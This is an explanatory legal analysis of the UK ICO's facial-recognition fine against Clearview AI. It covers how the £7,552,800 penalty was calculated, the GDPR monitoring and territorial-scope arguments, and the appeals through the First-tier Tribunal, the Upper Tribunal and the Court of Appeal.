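The ICO rejected the idea that anyone may use a photograph for any purpose once it is public. Many photographs of a person are posted by other people. A person can also make a photograph private later, and the ICO saw no sign that Clearview would then remove its copy. Anyone who wanted to exercise their rights had to send the company another photograph of themselves, which the ICO considered a significant deterrent.

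In its written objections, Clearview discussed jurisdiction at length but did not argue that, if the law did apply, it had complied. The ICO said any such argument would be "hopeless". Clearview nevertheless disputed the breaches when it appealed.

The ICO called the breaches negligent. It accepted that Clearview seemed to sincerely believe the law did not apply, but thought the company should have recognised a very significant risk that it did.

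### How the ICO reached £7,552,800

The ICO's policy sets out five steps for calculating a fine. The ICO set no amount for the first, the removal of financial gain, because it had no turnover figures.

The second step reflects how serious the breach was. The ICO chose a starting point of £7.5 million, "just below the mid-point" of the permitted range, which went up to £17.5 million. It then considered aggravating factors, deterrence and mitigating factors, and left the amount unchanged.

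The middle of that range is £8.75 million, about £1.2 million more than the fine. The fine of £7,552,800 was exactly €9 million at the exchange rate of 25 April 2022. The fixed maximum under the EU's GDPR is €20 million, so the ICO may have chosen a round figure in euros just below the middle of the European range and converted it to pounds.

The ICO gave little explanation for the amount. It said it had reconsidered the penalty after reading Clearview's objections, but did not explain why it had cut the provisional figure by more than half. It called the breaches "an extremely serious failure" and cited its own policy that using invasive new technology can lead to action at the "upper end of the scale", yet it set its starting figure below the middle of the scale. Clearview complained that the ICO had not consulted a panel of non-executive advisers, which the policy allows but does not require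 for fines above £1 million.

### The monitoring test

Clearview has no office in the UK. Article 3(2)(b) of the UK GDPR covers a company abroad if its processing is "related to" monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK, as far as that behaviour takes place there. The EU GDPR has the same test for people in the EU.

The ICO divided Clearview's work into building the database and running searches. Clearview alone was responsible for the database, since its customers had no say in which pictures it collected. Clearview and the customer shared responsibility for each search, because Clearview decided which customers and purposes to accept and the customer decided whose face to search for.

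The ICO argued that both activities related to monitoring by customers. If a police officer in Brazil searches for a British suspect and the results show him at work in London and with friends in Leeds, the officer learns what the man does, where and with whom, possibly over several years. Clearview runs the search, and it built the database so that its customers could do this.

Clearview replied that only its customers did any monitoring, so Article 3(2)(b) could not apply to its own processing. It also argued that courts should read a law narrowly when the law applies to foreign companies. The ICO answered that the narrow reading would let a company scrape data worldwide and avoid the law by basing itself in a country with weaker protection.

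### The First-tier Tribunal's decision for Clearview

Clearview appealed on 29 June 2022 to the First-tier Tribunal, which hears challenges to the ICO's decisions. The tribunal held a three-day hearing that November on jurisdiction alone. It ruled on 17 October 2023 and apologised for the delay. The Upper Tribunal's judgment on the next appeal, *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025), reproduces much of that decision.

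Some of the tribunal's findings, based on evidence from Clearview's general counsel, differ from what the company had told the Canadian regulators. Clearview had said that it held no names, but the tribunal found that when Clearview's crawlers copy a picture from a social media profile, they also copy the profile's name and description. The company had also said that it obeyed robots.txt, but the tribunal found that it used contractors whose crawlers ignored those instructions.

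Another finding was that, after a legal settlement in Illinois in May 2022, Clearview blocked searches of photographs whose location data placed them in the state. It also stopped making templates from images on servers with Illinois internet addresses, or from web pages with words such as "Chicago" in their URLs. Clearview could presumably have built a similar filter for the UK, though it would have missed many pictures because only about 2% of the images came with location data.

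The tribunal reasoned that a description of behaviour needs a verb, because it must cover what a person is doing and not just their name or height. Identifying someone was therefore not enough to count as monitoring. But customers also wanted to know where people were, what they did and whom they knew, and one customer had used search results to work out where to arrest someone. The tribunal held that this was monitoring, even if it involved only one search.

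The tribunal found that the territorial test was met because Clearview's processing had no purpose other than its customers' monitoring, and so was related to it. The tribunal did not think that Clearview itself monitored anyone, because sorting faces by mathematical similarity reveals nothing about behaviour.

Clearview won on material scope, meaning the kinds of activity the law covers. The GDPR does not apply to processing done as part of an activity "outside the scope of Union law", and the UK GDPR keeps that exclusion. By the time the ICO issued its notices, Clearview's customers were all outside the UK and the EU, in countries including the US, Brazil and Mexico. The tribunal accepted that all of them, including some private contractors, did law enforcement or national security work. Neither side thought that UK law could regulate foreign governments, and the tribunal concluded that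 Clearview's processing was outside the law's scope too.

This last step was weak because an exemption for a foreign police force does not obviously extend to a company that sells it a service, and the tribunal did not explain why it should. Clearview had not made that argument itself, and its barrister later accepted that the company had concentrated on territorial scope.

### The Upper Tribunal's answer on foreign state clients

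The ICO appealed on four grounds. Three judges of the Upper Tribunal heard the case in June 2025, and the charity Privacy International intervened in support of the ICO. On 6 October, the judges upheld three of the grounds.

The ICO's failed ground of appeal concerned the free trials for British police, which ran from June 2019 to March 2020. It said the first tribunal should have considered whether those trials gave the ICO jurisdiction. But the ICO had not pursued the point in its submissions to that tribunal, including a 77-page written response, so the judges found that the tribunal had made no legal error by not addressing it. The ICO probably missed an opportunity, because the trials were Clearview's most direct connection with the UK and did not involve foreign governments.

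Two of the successful grounds concerned material scope. The judges heard three interpretations of "outside the scope of Union law":

- The ICO said the phrase covered everything beyond the EU's powers, including the acts of foreign states.
- Privacy International said it covered only matters that EU member states had kept for themselves, such as their own national security.
- Clearview said it also protected private companies whose processing was bound up with the work of a foreign state.

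The judges preferred Privacy International's reading. Barristers for both Clearview and the charity had compared the EU to a members' club, and the judges thought it would be strange for the club's rules to deal with non-members.

Clearview's barrister, Anya Proops, argued that the company's processing and the customer's merge when the customer uploads a probe image, like "two sides of the same coin". The judges disagreed because the customer's upload and Clearview's search are separate tasks, done one after the other. Clearview had also collected and sorted the photographs before any customer was involved.

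The judges then considered whether international law still protected Clearview. States generally do not regulate one another's official acts, and everyone agreed that the ICO could not take action against foreign police forces. But the judges knew of no legal authority extending that protection to a private company that sells its services independently and is not the state's agent. Clearview did not claim to be a state's agent. It also had to prove that its private contractor customers were exercising state authority, and the evidence did not show this.

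This analysis is more convincing because it leaves foreign police free to investigate as they choose, while a private supplier remains answerable for its own database. Clearview's best reply was that regulating the supplier changes the tools available to foreign police. It does, but many rules that apply to companies with government customers also change the tools available to those customers.

### Monitoring without anyone watching

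The remaining successful ground was that Clearview itself monitored people's behaviour. Clearview said that nobody at the company could see the data and that its software sorted pictures by face, not behaviour. It argued that monitoring required further analysis or active watching.

The ICO's barrister, Jamie Susskind, gave the example of a hotel that keeps a security camera running in its lobby. The judges agreed that the hotel is monitoring people even if nobody ever watches the footage, because it records the footage so that someone can watch it if necessary. One of the GDPR's recitals, which explain its purpose, supports this approach by referring to the "potential subsequent use" of profiling techniques.

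They also thought it made sense for a monitoring system to sort its data by person. For example, the evidence included pictures of an American man smoking, performing music and carrying a handgun, along with his police mugshots. Clearview had already gathered and sorted these pictures, so they would have been ready even if no customer had ever searched for him.

The judges concluded that automated collection, sorting and storage can be monitoring, even with no human involved, if the purpose is to allow later profiling, including by someone else.

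The camera example is a good answer to the claim that monitoring requires a person to watch, but it fits Clearview's method of collection less well. A hotel camera records everyone who passes through one place, while Clearview gathers pictures that other people posted. Clearview's repeated crawling and sorting by face make up for much of that difference, because together they can produce a record of one person over time. The wider concern is how many other companies the definition might cover, since search engines also collect and organise pictures of people. That will depend largely on how strictly courts apply the condition about later profiling.

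The Upper Tribunal gave a second basis for jurisdiction in case it was wrong about the first. It held that even if only Clearview's customers monitor people, Clearview's processing is "related to" that monitoring. Proops accepted that this reading was "tenable" and that Clearview would be in "grave difficulty" if the case turned on the ordinary meaning of the words. She relied instead on the principle that laws should have as little effect abroad as possible. The judges replied that Article 3(2)(b) expressly applies to companies abroad, so they had no reason to choose the narrowest reading.

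Clearview also said it could not know what its customers did with the results. But it marketed the service as a way to learn about people as well as identify them.

The evidence was weakest on whether foreign customers had monitored people in the UK. The first tribunal had no direct proof that any search by a foreign customer had returned a UK resident. It inferred from the size of the database and the international nature of crime that this had more likely than not happened, and the Upper Tribunal accepted the inference. Such proof is unnecessary if Clearview itself monitors people by building the database.

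### Was the fine reinstated?

On the second appeal, the Upper Tribunal set aside the decision against the ICO, so the two notices were no longer invalid for lack of jurisdiction. It did not uphold the fine, but sent the case back to a new panel of the First-tier Tribunal to decide the rest of Clearview's appeal on the basis that the ICO had jurisdiction. Biometric Update's *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI, clarifies GDPR scope* is therefore only partly right in reporting that the appeal had "restored" the fine.

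Clearview could still argue there that it had not broken the law, or that the notices were disproportionate because so little of its activity concerned the UK. The Upper Tribunal said proportionality should be considered at that stage. The panel could also change the amount of the fine. Clearview's case on the breaches looks weak, because its written objections before the fine offered no defence to them. The amount looks easier to challenge, because the ICO explained it only briefly.

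In December 2025 the Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission to appeal again, according to the update to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The new panel's hearing would have to wait if Clearview appealed.

### The Court of Appeal hearing

The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. The regulator now appeared as the Information Commission, according to Crane (2026), in *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope*, and Privacy International intervened again. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the three grounds, relying on the charity's written argument for Clearview's side of the case:

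1. Does Clearview itself monitor the behaviour of people in the UK?
2. If not, is its processing related to monitoring by its customers?
3. If it is, does the processing escape the UK GDPR because it is part of a service to foreign states?

Clearview argues that the answer to the first two questions is no and the answer to the third is yes. The regulator is defending the Upper Tribunal's decision, which was in the regulator's favour on all three. Privacy International supports the regulator on the first two and made its own detailed argument on the third, saying that only governments can claim the protection given to states. Rijo reports that Clearview does not claim state immunity for itself. Its argument depends on its customers' status, much as it did in the Upper Tribunal, where Clearview said that a court should disregard monitoring by customers whom the law cannot regulate.

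The regulator can defeat the appeal by winning either the first ground alone or both of the others. The first is probably its riskiest, because the definition of monitoring is new and broad. In *Soriano*, an earlier case about articles on one man, a Court of Appeal judge said that merely assembling a collection of data about someone's behaviour "might not" be monitoring. The regulator's argument about the words "related to" is stronger, given what Proops conceded about their ordinary meaning. If it loses the first ground but wins that one, the outcome could depend on the foreign state clients.

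According to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026), Clearview also argued that an order to delete data could end its business. This is possible if the company cannot tell which of its pictures show UK residents, because it might then have to delete far more than their data to be sure of complying. But the difficulty comes largely from Clearview's decision to collect faces everywhere without recording where people live, and the Illinois filter suggests that it could identify at least some of the UK residents' pictures. The argument is more relevant to whether the order is proportionate than to whether the ICO had the power to make it.

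No judgment had appeared by early December 2026. If Clearview wins, both notices will fall for lack of jurisdiction, unless the regulator appeals to the Supreme Court and wins. If the regulator wins, the case should go back to the First-tier Tribunal for the hearing on the breaches and the penalty.

The ICO cannot collect the fine in the meantime. Payment was due by 17 June 2022, but the ICO said in the penalty notice that it would not enforce payment until all relevant appeals were over. It could then ask a British court for an order to recover the money, which would go to the government. Clearview has no known staff or revenue in the UK, so the ICO might find nothing there to collect even with an order.
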